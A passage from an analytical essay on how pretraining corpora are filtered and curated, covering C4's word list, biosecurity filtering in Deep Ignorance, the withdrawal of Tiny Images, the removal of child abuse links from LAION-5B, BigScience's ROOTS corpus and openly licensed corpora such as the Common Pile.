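Dodge and colleagues asked developers to stop filtering with word lists, and anyone who builds a corpus from Common Crawl can do that at once. The objection assumes that a critic of filtering owes developers another source of text, but this change doesn't require one. The version of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published without the list has 27 percent more text than the filtered version. This repair easily passes the supply and cost tests, since deleting a step takes no labour and almost no computation.

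Dropping the word list also brings back the pornography, so most developers would want a replacement. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, uses a list of blocked web addresses instead, so a medical site isn't blocked for using a listed word. A classifier can also judge a page as a whole. *Towards Safer Pretraining* distinguishes pages about a harmful topic from pages that are toxic in intent, and introduces a model, HarmFormer, to filter them. Such a model could in principle tell a page that discusses hate speech from one that engages in it. It would still need testing on the dialects that C4's list removed, because a classifier can also wrongly remove these speakers' text, and this is harder to notice than with a word list.

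That test is feasible at scale. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention one team that ran it. The developers of Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. A developer who finds a disparity can raise the threshold at which the classifier deletes text, retrain the classifier on better examples, or delete single sentences instead of whole pages. Similarly, running the language filter on each paragraph would save the English half of a bilingual page. Developers can also select documents by their measured effect on a trained model, but this needs much more computation.

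Changing a quality filter has an uncertain effect on capability, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* suggests that developers have some room to do it. It reports that selecting text with a quality classifier improves a model's performance on tasks, but does not necessarily make the model better at predicting the high-quality text used as the reference. Training on the selected pages can even work better than training on the reference text itself. If the benefit comes mainly from removing junk, as the title implies, a developer may be able to keep more home inspectors' pages with little loss of capability. Nobody has shown this for the groups that Lucy and colleagues studied, though testing it with the fixed recipes of *DataComp-LM* would take fairly little compute.

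Repairs to the filters leave the scrape in place, so they fail the independence test and do nothing for writers who never agreed to the use of their text. They also can't recover text that the crawler never collected. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51 percent of C4's pages were hosted in the United States, while India had only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03 percent. These figures are rough because websites are often hosted abroad, but changing a filter's threshold would not close gaps this large.

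### Why a technical topic is easier to filter than prejudice

Filtering can work very well when the target is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to build models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them, which makes safeguards added after pretraining easy to undo.

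They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects. A program then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, 8.42 percent of the total. The strong version of the filter deleted everything flagged. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

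O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters with and without the filter, as the capability test requires, on 550 billion tokens that came mostly from the same web text as DCLM-Baseline. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on questions unrelated to biology. On questions about the filtered subjects, they scored close to chance when no possible answers were listed. They resisted relearning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods withstood.

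The strong filter works much like C4's word list. Both delete whole documents that contain listed terms, and both remove around one document in twelve or thirteen. This method therefore does not explain why one filter succeeded and the other became a cautionary example. O'Brien and colleagues had a clearer target, but they also held the filter to a less demanding standard, testing whether other knowledge survived without examining whose writing was removed. They acknowledge that deleting so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

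They attribute the success to the fact that precise technical knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. A model cannot easily work out a laboratory procedure from unrelated text, so deleting the few documents that describe it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Toxicity, by contrast, is a behavioral tendency that requires no rare facts. A model that has learned ordinary English and some idea of what people dislike can produce an insult with very little further training.

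O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but other results fit it. Two teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from their training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one team's models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant. Removing toxic text can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity.

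Prejudice is often spread across many documents, so a filter has nothing obvious to delete. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in the paragraphs of C4 that mention Jewish or Arab people. In the paragraphs with "Jewish", 73.2 percent of these words were positive, compared with 65.7 percent in those with "Arab". A difference in tone like this can arise from millions of accurate, polite sentences, for instance if news reports mention Arab people mostly in connection with wars. A question-answering model trained partly on C4 showed a bias in the same direction, though Dodge and colleagues did not establish that the text caused it.

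Choosing different sources can change the balance. The gap was 4.5 percentage points in C4's articles from the *New York Times* and zero in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce a particular bias by choosing which websites to include, but they doubt that this would work for many biases at once, since a site that is balanced on one subject may be skewed on another.

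It is also harder to agree on what to remove when filtering for social harm than when filtering for dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues started with documents that specialists had already assembled, and even then they avoided deciding where acceptable biology ends by adopting an existing test as their definition. Whether text is socially harmful depends on who is speaking and to whom. Some Black speakers use a word as a friendly address that is a slur from anyone else, and C4's list treats both uses alike.

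Even for technical knowledge, the evidence comes only from fairly small models and multiple-choice tests. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine could regain some of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers now say they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but that none gives precise details of what they remove, how much they remove, or how they checked the result.

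## Tiny Images and LAION-5B, where criticism came without a replacement

Developers can repair a filter while still using the corpus, but critics of Tiny Images and LAION-5B found faults so serious that the makers took the datasets offline. Neither group of critics had a replacement to offer, so both cases bear on the normative claim that criticism without a replacement should not change practice. The makers had gathered the images much as developers gather text, using software to collect them from the web without asking the people in them.

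### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman created 80 Million Tiny Images, usually called Tiny Images, in 2006 for research on object recognition. They entered nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, into image search engines and labelled each picture with the noun that had returned it. Their paper, *80 million tiny images*, reports 79,302,017 images and 75,062 nouns. They stored every image at 32 by 32 pixels because experiments had shown that people cope very well with low resolution.

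WordNet's nouns include slurs, so Tiny Images had slurs as labels. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) listed some of these categories and noted that nobody had audited the dataset before, although other researchers had cited it more than 1,700 times by VentureBeat's count. VentureBeat also reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word, and others with terms such as "child molester". Prabhu and Birhane also objected that the people pictured had not consented. The dataset's makers had estimated that 23 percent of the images had people in them.

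Prabhu and Birhane had no substitute for Tiny Images, but they proposed remedies. They urged its makers to delete the offensive categories. The makers of ImageNet, a set of 14 million images, planned to do the same with 1,593 of their 2,832 categories of people. Prabhu and Birhane also suggested that curators could pay people to pose for new pictures where a category was worth keeping but its existing pictures were not. They worried that only rich institutions might be able to afford such a dataset, and that most of the people in it might be poor. They also proposed blurring faces and publishing each dataset with an "audit card" that states its purpose and known defects.

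The makers withdrew Tiny Images on 29 June 2020. Torralba at first said it was offline so that the offending images and categories could be removed, according to Futurism, but the withdrawal became permanent. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) reproduces the makers' explanation that the dataset was too large, and its images too small for people to recognise easily, so manual inspection, "even if feasible", could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image. They asked other researchers to delete their copies.

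Ten people, each viewing one image a second for 2,000 hours a year, could have looked at every image in just over a year, so the number of images was not a decisive obstacle to checking them by hand. The images' small size is a better reason for not doing so, although the makers had originally argued that images this small were still recognisable. At 32 by 32 pixels, it is presumably easier to recognise a beach than to tell whether a woman on it knew she was being photographed.

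Deleting the offensive categories would have been much easier, because someone only had to read the list of nouns, which takes about 100 hours at five seconds a noun. The makers could therefore have made the main repair Prabhu and Birhane requested, but it would have left offensive pictures filed under harmless nouns and done nothing about consent.

Tiny Images had no successor, but researchers could still use ImageNet, which Prabhu and Birhane also criticised, or CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of pictures from Tiny Images with new labels. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) lists other changes that followed criticism of image datasets, including the retraction of the face dataset MS-Celeb and the blurring of people's faces in other sets.

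*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses the withdrawal of Tiny Images to argue that even a few problematic samples can cancel the advantage of a very large dataset. The history of LAION-5B, which is 74 times as large as Tiny Images, suggests otherwise.

### The repair of LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, made LAION-5B from Common Crawl and used filters against illegal content. The dataset contains 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the images. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset.

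*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about the search in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The search began after someone outside Stanford, who had failed to get anyone to act, reported suspicious material in the dataset.

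The team started work in about September 2023. Looking for such images on purpose is illegal, so the researchers used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image from its web address and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. At the service's default limit of about five addresses a second, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years, so the researchers began with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally look at them.

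The team then used the numerical description of each image's content that came with LAION-5B to find hundreds of thousands of images on themes similar to the confirmed matches, and put those through PhotoDNA too. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn flagged possible abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the team passed the most likely ones to the Canadian centre. The team also compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

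This produced 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. Both figures are probably too low, because about 30 percent of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he found.

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December, the day before the report came out, that it was temporarily taking down its datasets. The report contained no alternative dataset, but Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* advises anyone collecting images to check them against lists of known abuse material, using PhotoDNA or the help of a child-safety organisation. Thiel said that LAION could have excluded every known abuse image this way when it assembled the dataset.

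Cleaning a published dataset was harder. Thiel at first hoped that someone could delete the bad links, but anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of abuse images. He told Hendrix that he had not found a safe way around this and that the dataset would need more drastic changes, such as removing all explicit material.

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION had received 14 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a list from Thiel. In early 2023 it had computed fingerprints of the original images to guard against tampering. It compared these with the lists and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone at LAION having to open an image.

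LAION also deleted enough other pairs that comparing the old and new versions of the dataset does not reveal which links were illegal. It removed about 65 million pairs that its software rated at least 95 percent likely to be unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version removed 176 million, including most of the pornography. According to the announcement, 5.5 billion pairs remain. The deletions it describes do not fully account for the difference from the original number, but most of the dataset clearly survived.

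LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but that bound applies only to images its partners already knew about. The comparison used exact fingerprints, and Thiel pointed out that these no longer match if anything in the image file changes. LAION is therefore too confident in saying that the figure refutes estimates of many thousands. The larger deletion may also have removed some unknown abuse images, but nobody can tell how many.

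The new version also did not affect models already trained on the old one, which Thiel considered the greater source of harm. He estimated that people had built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and described several recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make explicit images of schoolchildren. His report called for ending distribution, where feasible, of models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but people who had already downloaded copies could keep them.

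LAION could remove child sexual abuse material from its dataset because the law defines it fairly precisely and other organisations had spent years cataloguing it. Their lists let LAION find links as rare as one in 2.6 million, which a random sample would probably have missed. The makers of Tiny Images had no comparable list of offensive or degrading pictures. After the removal, LAION-5B still contained pictures of people who had never agreed to their use.

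### Whether a critic owes a replacement

The makers of both datasets withdrew them before anyone had offered a substitute. This doesn't prove that they were right to, but it is hard to argue that LAION should have kept links to child abuse online until Thiel had built a clean dataset of the same size. A defender of the objection could reply that researchers lost little, since they went without LAION-5B for only eight months and had other datasets to use, whereas a company that withdrew its language model might lose its main product. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim much narrower, because whether a critic needs a replacement then depends on how much people would lose by doing without.

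The best argument for the objection is that a choice should be judged against its alternatives. A biased program may still be less biased than the officials it would assist. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) accepts this, although it is critical of such programs. It tells researchers to compare software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court with other software and with the way judges already decide.

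LAION describes itself as a small non-profit that cannot clean up the public web alone. An organisation with such limited resources can reasonably start with the complaints that come with a workable remedy.

However, a developer can also repair the dataset or stop using it, even without a replacement. If a practice does more harm than good, stopping is better than continuing, even when nothing can take its place. Thiel made this argument when he called the models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a pretty clear net negative". One can dispute his judgement because he did not estimate the models' benefits, but his argument did not require him to build a better image generator.

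Finding a fault also takes different skills from fixing it. Thiel had a background in computer security and child safety and knew how to search for abuse images without viewing them, but not how to publish a clean version of the dataset safely. LAION worked that out later, with fingerprints and partners of its own. If Thiel had withheld his findings until he had a solution, the links would have stayed online longer.

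American employment law, as Selbst and colleagues describe it, suggests how to divide the burden of proof between critics and developers. A hiring test comes under suspicion if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of another. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the complainant has to show that an equally effective and less discriminatory test existed and that the employer refused to use it. By analogy, critics of a corpus would first have to demonstrate harm, then its developers would have to justify the practice, and only then would critics have to offer an alternative. Rogers similarly wants the burden to fall on developers. The analogy is limited, because a court decides who wins a case, not what critics morally owe.

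Some argue that whoever profits from a practice has a duty to fix it. That applies more to the companies that built products with LAION-5B than to LAION, which gave the dataset away and warned against using it in products. LAION nevertheless accepted full accountability for the accuracy of what it publishes. Control seems to matter as much as profit, because only LAION could release a corrected version under its own name, and only the companies could withdraw their models.

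LAION did think its critics owed it a warning. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before the report appeared, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers normally tell the maker about a fault before publishing it, so that there is time to fix it. Stanford had reported the links to child-protection organisations, which could get the images themselves taken down, but LAION could have withdrawn its dataset sooner if Stanford had told it too. Giving notice takes much less work than building a replacement and is fairer to ask of a critic.

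### The option of not building

Selbst and colleagues use the term "solutionism trap" for the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. People who begin with a technology and then look for ways to improve it never ask whether anyone should build it. Instead of using software to assess defendants, for example, a court system could make pretrial release the rule for people charged with nonviolent crimes, and would then have less need for predictions about them.

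Selbst and colleagues identify two situations in which starting with technology is likely to be a mistake. The first is when people disagree about what is fair, or their views are changing, because software would lock in one answer. The second is when the social setting is too complex or too poorly understood to model, so an approximation may well make matters worse. They add that researchers in human-computer interaction had already warned designers about applying technology where it does not fit. They accept that software may still be the best option, or that the law may require it.

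A demand for a replacement can lead into this trap because it assumes that there must be a corpus of the same size for the same purpose, and leaves open only where to get it. The proposal to collect only as much text as one can document rejects that assumption. The makers of Tiny Images also rejected it when they decided not to repair the dataset.

Refusing to build is easier to defend for a tool with one purpose, though. A court that rejects a risk assessment can go on holding hearings, and people can compare the results. A language model has many uses. The objection is partly right, because anyone who calls for an end to training such models has to account for losing all of those uses, and the lack of a replacement makes that loss larger.

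The objection does not rebut a finding of harm, because the links were in LAION-5B whether or not a cleaner dataset existed. It also does not count against a call for disclosure, since a developer can list its sources and keep using them. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspected that models trained on secret data had the same problem to varying degrees. If critics had to supply a replacement before anyone listened, developers who keep their data secret would be the safest from criticism, since outsiders cannot design a substitute for a corpus they have never seen.

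## Text chosen by volunteers and communities

BigScience, an open research project begun in May 2021, tried to build a large corpus much as Bender and colleagues had recommended, by choosing what to include. This approach is called participatory curation, in which the people who speak a language, or whom the text concerns, choose, supply or govern the text. Some of the critics joined the project. Angelina McMillan-Major, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and Anna Rogers helped write the paper on the corpus, and Jesse Dodge, first author of the C4 audit, also worked on the data. The project produced ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and BLOOM, a model trained on it.

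### How BigScience built ROOTS

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project and hundreds of them worked directly on something it released. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of countries as 60.

The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, they added other Niger-Congo languages alongside Swahili and other Indic languages alongside Hindi and Urdu. After that, any three fluent speakers could add a language if they promised to select its sources and guide the processing. The final list includes Basque but not Russian, German or Japanese.

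Volunteers catalogued possible sources before anyone collected the text. They filled in an online form at hackathons that BigScience ran with groups such as Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages. People outside the project could take part, according to *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022). The catalogue grew to 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language group. Other participants added Arabic datasets and proposed 456 websites to cover more regions.

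BigScience then asked some data holders for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a collection of scientific papers. It kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing to respect each source's terms. Because of licences, privacy risks and these agreements, it could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS.

BigScience took the text of the chosen websites from Common Crawl's archive. It extracted text from 539 sites, cleaned it, and dropped every site with less than 2 megabytes left, after which only 147 datasets remained. This cut-off probably removed many small local sites, which volunteers may well have proposed for regional variety.

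Fluent speakers also helped adjust how each source was cleaned, using a tool that showed what each step deleted. In one dataset, a rule for removing menus and other repeated lines had deleted much of the article text, because the same article appeared at several web addresses. The dataset grew from 7 megabytes to 134 after the correction.

This work produced 62 percent of ROOTS. The other 38 percent comes from a version of the OSCAR corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Laurençon and colleagues added it because they wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which relied heavily on crawled text, and because they were missing about a third of the text their computing budget called for.

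The volunteers used OSCAR only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters. The speakers set limits on repetition and special characters, and a minimum for function words, which spam pages tend to lack. They also listed words typical of pornographic spam. Unlike C4's list, these lists were meant to avoid general terms about sexuality and to flag few legitimate pages. The filters removed 5 percent of the documents in Basque, 17 percent in English and 49 percent in Bengali. This variation may come partly from how strict the speakers were and partly from the quality of the crawl in each language.

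### How BLOOM compared with web-trained models

ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens. BigScience trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens by repeating some of the text. The closest comparison is OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, trained mainly on English text, including many web pages. On a set of English reasoning and comprehension tasks, BLOOM was generally behind OPT when the prompt contained no worked example, and level or ahead when it contained one, but many of these scores were close to chance. On HELM, a broader English test, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than OPT.

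BLOOM was better than OPT at summarising text in several languages. On a programming test, it solved 15.5 percent of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, which has about a ninth as many parameters and was trained on The Pile, solved 15.4 percent.

These results don't isolate the effect of the text, because BLOOM had other disadvantages. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured two of them on 1.3-billion-parameter models, using 27 English tasks on which guessing scores 33.3. A model trained on OSCAR text in 13 languages scored 38.55, while one trained on the same number of tokens in English alone scored 41.72. In a separate trial, adding a normalisation layer lowered the score from 43.46 to 42.24. BigScience used this layer in BLOOM anyway to keep training stable.

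BLOOM was also trained on only about two tokens per parameter, whereas research published during its training recommended about 20. GPT-3 had the same shortage, so this better explains why BLOOM fell behind later models than why it failed to beat its contemporaries.

In the same small trials, models trained on English text from The Pile, C4 and OSCAR scored 42.79, 42.77 and 41.72. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing curated sources with crawled text works better than crawled text alone, but The Pile's lead over C4 is far too small to support this. OSCAR's lower score is a clearer result. ROOTS took its crawled text from OSCAR, and although it used a later, improved version, that text may still have held BLOOM back. To measure the effect of the volunteers' choices, someone would have to compare ROOTS with ordinary crawled text in the same languages and proportions.

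### Scaling from 341 billion tokens to 15 trillion

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 44 times as large as ROOTS, but building one this way would not take 44 times as much human work. Developers have to find speakers of each language and set its filters only once, however much text there is. They could then apply the same filters to many more Common Crawl snapshots for little more than the cost of computing. Someone would have to recheck the settings occasionally because the web changes. For example, spam has recently increased in Common Crawl's Chinese text.

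Finding sources, asking permission and adjusting the cleaning take more work as the number of sources grows. The 485 datasets in the chosen part of ROOTS contain roughly 211 billion tokens, an average of about 440 million each. At that size, 15 trillion tokens would require about 34,000 datasets. A developer who used each text four times would need 3.75 trillion unique tokens, or about 8,600 datasets, nearly 18 times as many as BigScience prepared. Large companies could afford to pay people to do this work, and larger sources would reduce the number of datasets needed.

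A bigger obstacle is that the text may not exist. The 21 Niger-Congo languages in ROOTS together make up 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.025 percent, of the corpus, even though Masakhane helped to look for sources. Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella. Volunteers can only select text that someone has written, though more of them might find further text in archives or on paper.

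### Choosing, supplying and governing text

The volunteers who worked on ROOTS mostly chose text that other people had already written. In some later projects, volunteers keep adding sources after the first release. *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project, Danish Dynaword. Anyone can propose a source, and the maintainers check that the text is readable, in Danish and under a traceable open licence. Each source comes with a description and a script, so others can collect the text again. Companies, government institutions, universities and individuals have contributed. The maintainers rejected the Danish part of another open collection because most of its scanned text was unreadable.

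Danish Dynaword has 4.8 billion tokens, over four times as many as its predecessor, Danish Gigaword. FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, has about 26 billion tokens of Danish. Enevoldsen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Dynaword and on Gigaword, and compared their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Perplexity was 26 percent lower on average for the models trained on Dynaword, and 18 percent lower when the amounts of text were equal, so the additional sources helped by more than just adding text. But Gigaword was also a curated corpus, so this comparison does not show how Dynaword would do against FineWeb.

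Reviewing contributions has been difficult because maintainers can't easily see what has changed in a dataset this large. Even a small correction is hard to approve, and somebody could slip in text designed to sabotage a model. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that better software will be needed.

*BabyBabelLM* (2025) covers 45 languages with the kind of text children might hear or read. For most languages, a researcher who knew the language selected the sources. But 16 of the 45 rely entirely on general-purpose multilingual datasets, which the project treats as a starting point.

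Volunteers can also supply new material, but this is slow. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) reports on a campaign to record speech in a Quechua language of southern Peru. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the campaign. They produced 66 hours of speech, of which 36 have been validated. Publicity can help attract volunteers. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes a similar collection that grew from 9 speakers to 971 between March and June 2024, during a media campaign that stressed the benefits for accessibility instead of AI.

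These projects record speech, mostly for speech recognition, and a transcript of 66 hours would contain well under a million words. Aya, an initiative of Cohere's research arm, collected text instead. Around 3,000 volunteers wrote or edited about 200,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. Developers use this kind of text after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions, but pretraining itself needs far more. If a million people each wrote 1,000 words every day for a year, they would produce about 490 billion tokens, or 3 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

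Communities can also govern how others use the text. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), another BigScience paper, proposes an organisation in which rights holders and other interested parties would jointly decide how to build and manage collections of language data. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge in the BLOOM paper that they could not fully establish this organisation before training began.

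Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has practised community governance of speech recordings since before BigScience began. It keeps control of the recordings and licenses them on terms meant to ensure that Māori people benefit. A single agreement can cover a whole archive, so the work of governance depends more on the number of rights holders than on the number of tokens. Klein asked in 2021 whether enough communities could govern enough text for a large model, and the answer is still unknown.

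### Token, unpaid and unrepresentative participation

Participation also has critics. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Mona Sloane and colleagues, 2020) warned that developers can use it to get free labour and a good reputation without giving participants any power. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Harini Suresh and colleagues, 2024) argued that it is hard for participants to meaningfully shape a general-purpose model because it has no definite setting or group of users. The paper recommended involving people closer to particular uses, such as medicine or journalism.

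BigScience let its participants make some decisions. Three people could add a language, and speakers could determine what the filters deleted. But participants could not decide against building a large model. *BigScience* (2022) describes the project as organised around producing one, and the project started after winning a grant of time on a French supercomputer. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), which is about speech data from queer people, goes further by recommending that community members formulate the project themselves where possible, rather than merely being consulted. This would also allow a community to decide against having a project at all.

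In return for their work, BigScience credited hundreds of contributors by name, which is worth more to a researcher than to most other speakers of a language. The Quechua project gave its volunteers certificates and vouchers. Unpaid work seems easier to justify when the volunteers can use the result freely than when a company will sell it. A company could also pay them, which would raise its costs but remove the objection to unpaid work.

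The complaint about representation is harder to answer. More of BigScience's participants came from the United States than from any other country. Laurençon and colleagues concede that relying on medium and large digitised sources still gives too much weight to privileged voices. Common Crawl isn't representative either, but people can at least look up which sources the volunteers chose for each language in ROOTS. That makes the imbalance easier to correct, though someone still has to find the missing speakers and persuade them to take part.

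Suresh and colleagues' argument applies to some decisions more than others. A Bengali speaker can recognise a page of spam without knowing what a model will be used for, so the model's breadth is no obstacle. But whether to keep a page of insults depends on the model's use, because a tool for moderating forums needs examples of abuse and a tutor for children probably doesn't.

### Rules set by people and applied by machines

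The crawled part of ROOTS suggests a compromise in which speakers of each language set the rules and software applies them to every page. The human work then grows with the number of languages instead of the number of pages. Laurençon and colleagues combined this method with hand-picked sources, but a developer could use it alone.

Other projects use human judgement to check the software. In *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (2025), speakers of under-served languages labelled web text at hackathons to create a test for programs that identify languages. These programs cause some of the losses that Lucy and colleagues measured. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, reports that the SpeakLeash Foundation, which works on Polish, received over 60,000 responses to a survey on toxicity.

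Some projects involve very few people. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus that went through six stages of automated cleaning. A single Somali-speaking author labelled the examples used to test language identification, so nobody can measure how often speakers would disagree about the labels. The project plans to add a second annotator. The corpus also leaves out Maay Maay, another language of Somalia.

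This design can only enforce rules about what software can measure. The cut-offs for ROOTS remove spam and broken text reasonably well, but they can't be used to check whether a writer gave permission. The speakers also set the cut-offs by looking at example pages, so they may have missed a dialect that was rare or absent in them.

Regular checks would reduce that risk with modest effort. At three minutes a page, a speaker could read 500 deleted pages in about 25 hours, enough to estimate the share of wrongly deleted pages to within 4 or 5 percentage points. Doing this in 46 languages would take about 1,150 hours, regardless of the size of the corpus. Each dialect would need its own sample, and the affected groups could help judge the results, as Stranisci and Hardmeier plan to do with anti-discrimination associations.

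### ROOTS and Dynaword on the five tests

Hand-picked text falls short on supply. Even with four passes, the chosen part of ROOTS would provide about 850 billion tokens, a seventh of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and some of that is GitHub code that BigScience selected by programming language and simple rules. The mixed design could supply trillions of tokens in major languages because it draws on the whole crawl. It also passes the cost test easily. Choosing thousands of sources by hand would be expensive, but a large developer could probably afford it.

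Neither corpus settles the question of capability. BLOOM shows that a very large model trained on a partly hand-picked corpus can perform about as well as some of its contemporaries, but not what the choice of text contributed. Enevoldsen and colleagues' models had only 1 billion parameters.

This approach remedies some harms better than others. ROOTS greatly reduces documentation debt, since each of its datasets has a known origin. It does much less about consent. Laurençon and colleagues say it is next to impossible to identify who wrote crawled pages and ask their permission. BLOOM was among the best models on HELM's measure of fairness and average on bias, but its English output was slightly more toxic than average. Its makers chose to filter for text written by people for people without judging its content, so they had not tried to remove all abuse.

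Much of ROOTS also fails the independence test. Besides the 38 percent from OSCAR, the pages from the chosen websites came from Common Crawl, and much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web corpus. Danish Dynaword is far more independent. Its maintainers left out the 100 million tokens of Common Crawl text in Danish Gigaword, and to their knowledge Dynaword has no synthetic or machine-translated text.

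## Training only on openly licensed text, or honouring opt-outs

Danish Dynaword accepts only openly licensed text, meaning text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Other projects have built corpora up to 400 times as large under the same rule. Their results help test a prediction OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's prediction

A House of Lords committee asked what options there were for building large language models without copyrighted data. OpenAI replied in its *written evidence (LLM0113)*, dated 5 December 2023, that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers almost everything people write, from blog posts to scraps of code and government documents. The only alternative it discussed was training on public domain books and drawings more than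 a century old, which it thought "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

Taken literally, the prediction is almost true by definition. A writer who publishes under a Creative Commons licence usually keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission in advance, so even a model trained only on Wikipedia uses copyrighted material. The more informative question is whether developers can do without text whose owners have given no permission. OpenAI's answer omits the large body of recent, openly licensed text. Its list of copyrighted material is also too broad, since text written by US federal government employees is in the public domain in the United States.

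The prediction concerns copyright only. Stereotypes, abuse and private details can all appear in text that a developer has every right to use.

### The Common Pile and Comma

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an 8-terabyte corpus of mostly English text from 30 openly licensed sources. The corpus includes scientific papers, patents, court rulings, computer code, parliamentary debates, wikis, books published before 1929 and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

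Licence labels are often wrong because people repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues therefore left out sources whose labels they did not trust, such as the scientific catalogue OpenAlex, and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites themselves and kept those where everything was openly licensed.

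Kandpal and colleagues filtered the corpus from 8 terabytes down to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token their figures imply. Almost two thirds of the original corpus was computer code, and they kept about 5 percent of that. Patents make up more than a third of the filtered corpus. They trained a small model on each of the larger sources to find out which were useful. They then used only a quarter of the patents but repeated many other sources six times, including the wikis and a large collection of scientific papers.

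Kandpal and colleagues trained two Comma models on this mixture, each with 7 billion parameters. The table compares them with models of similar size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. The scores are averages of the results that the researchers report, and the last column leaves out the two coding tests.

| Model | Tokens read | All 11 tests | 9 tests without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
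| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 56.4 |
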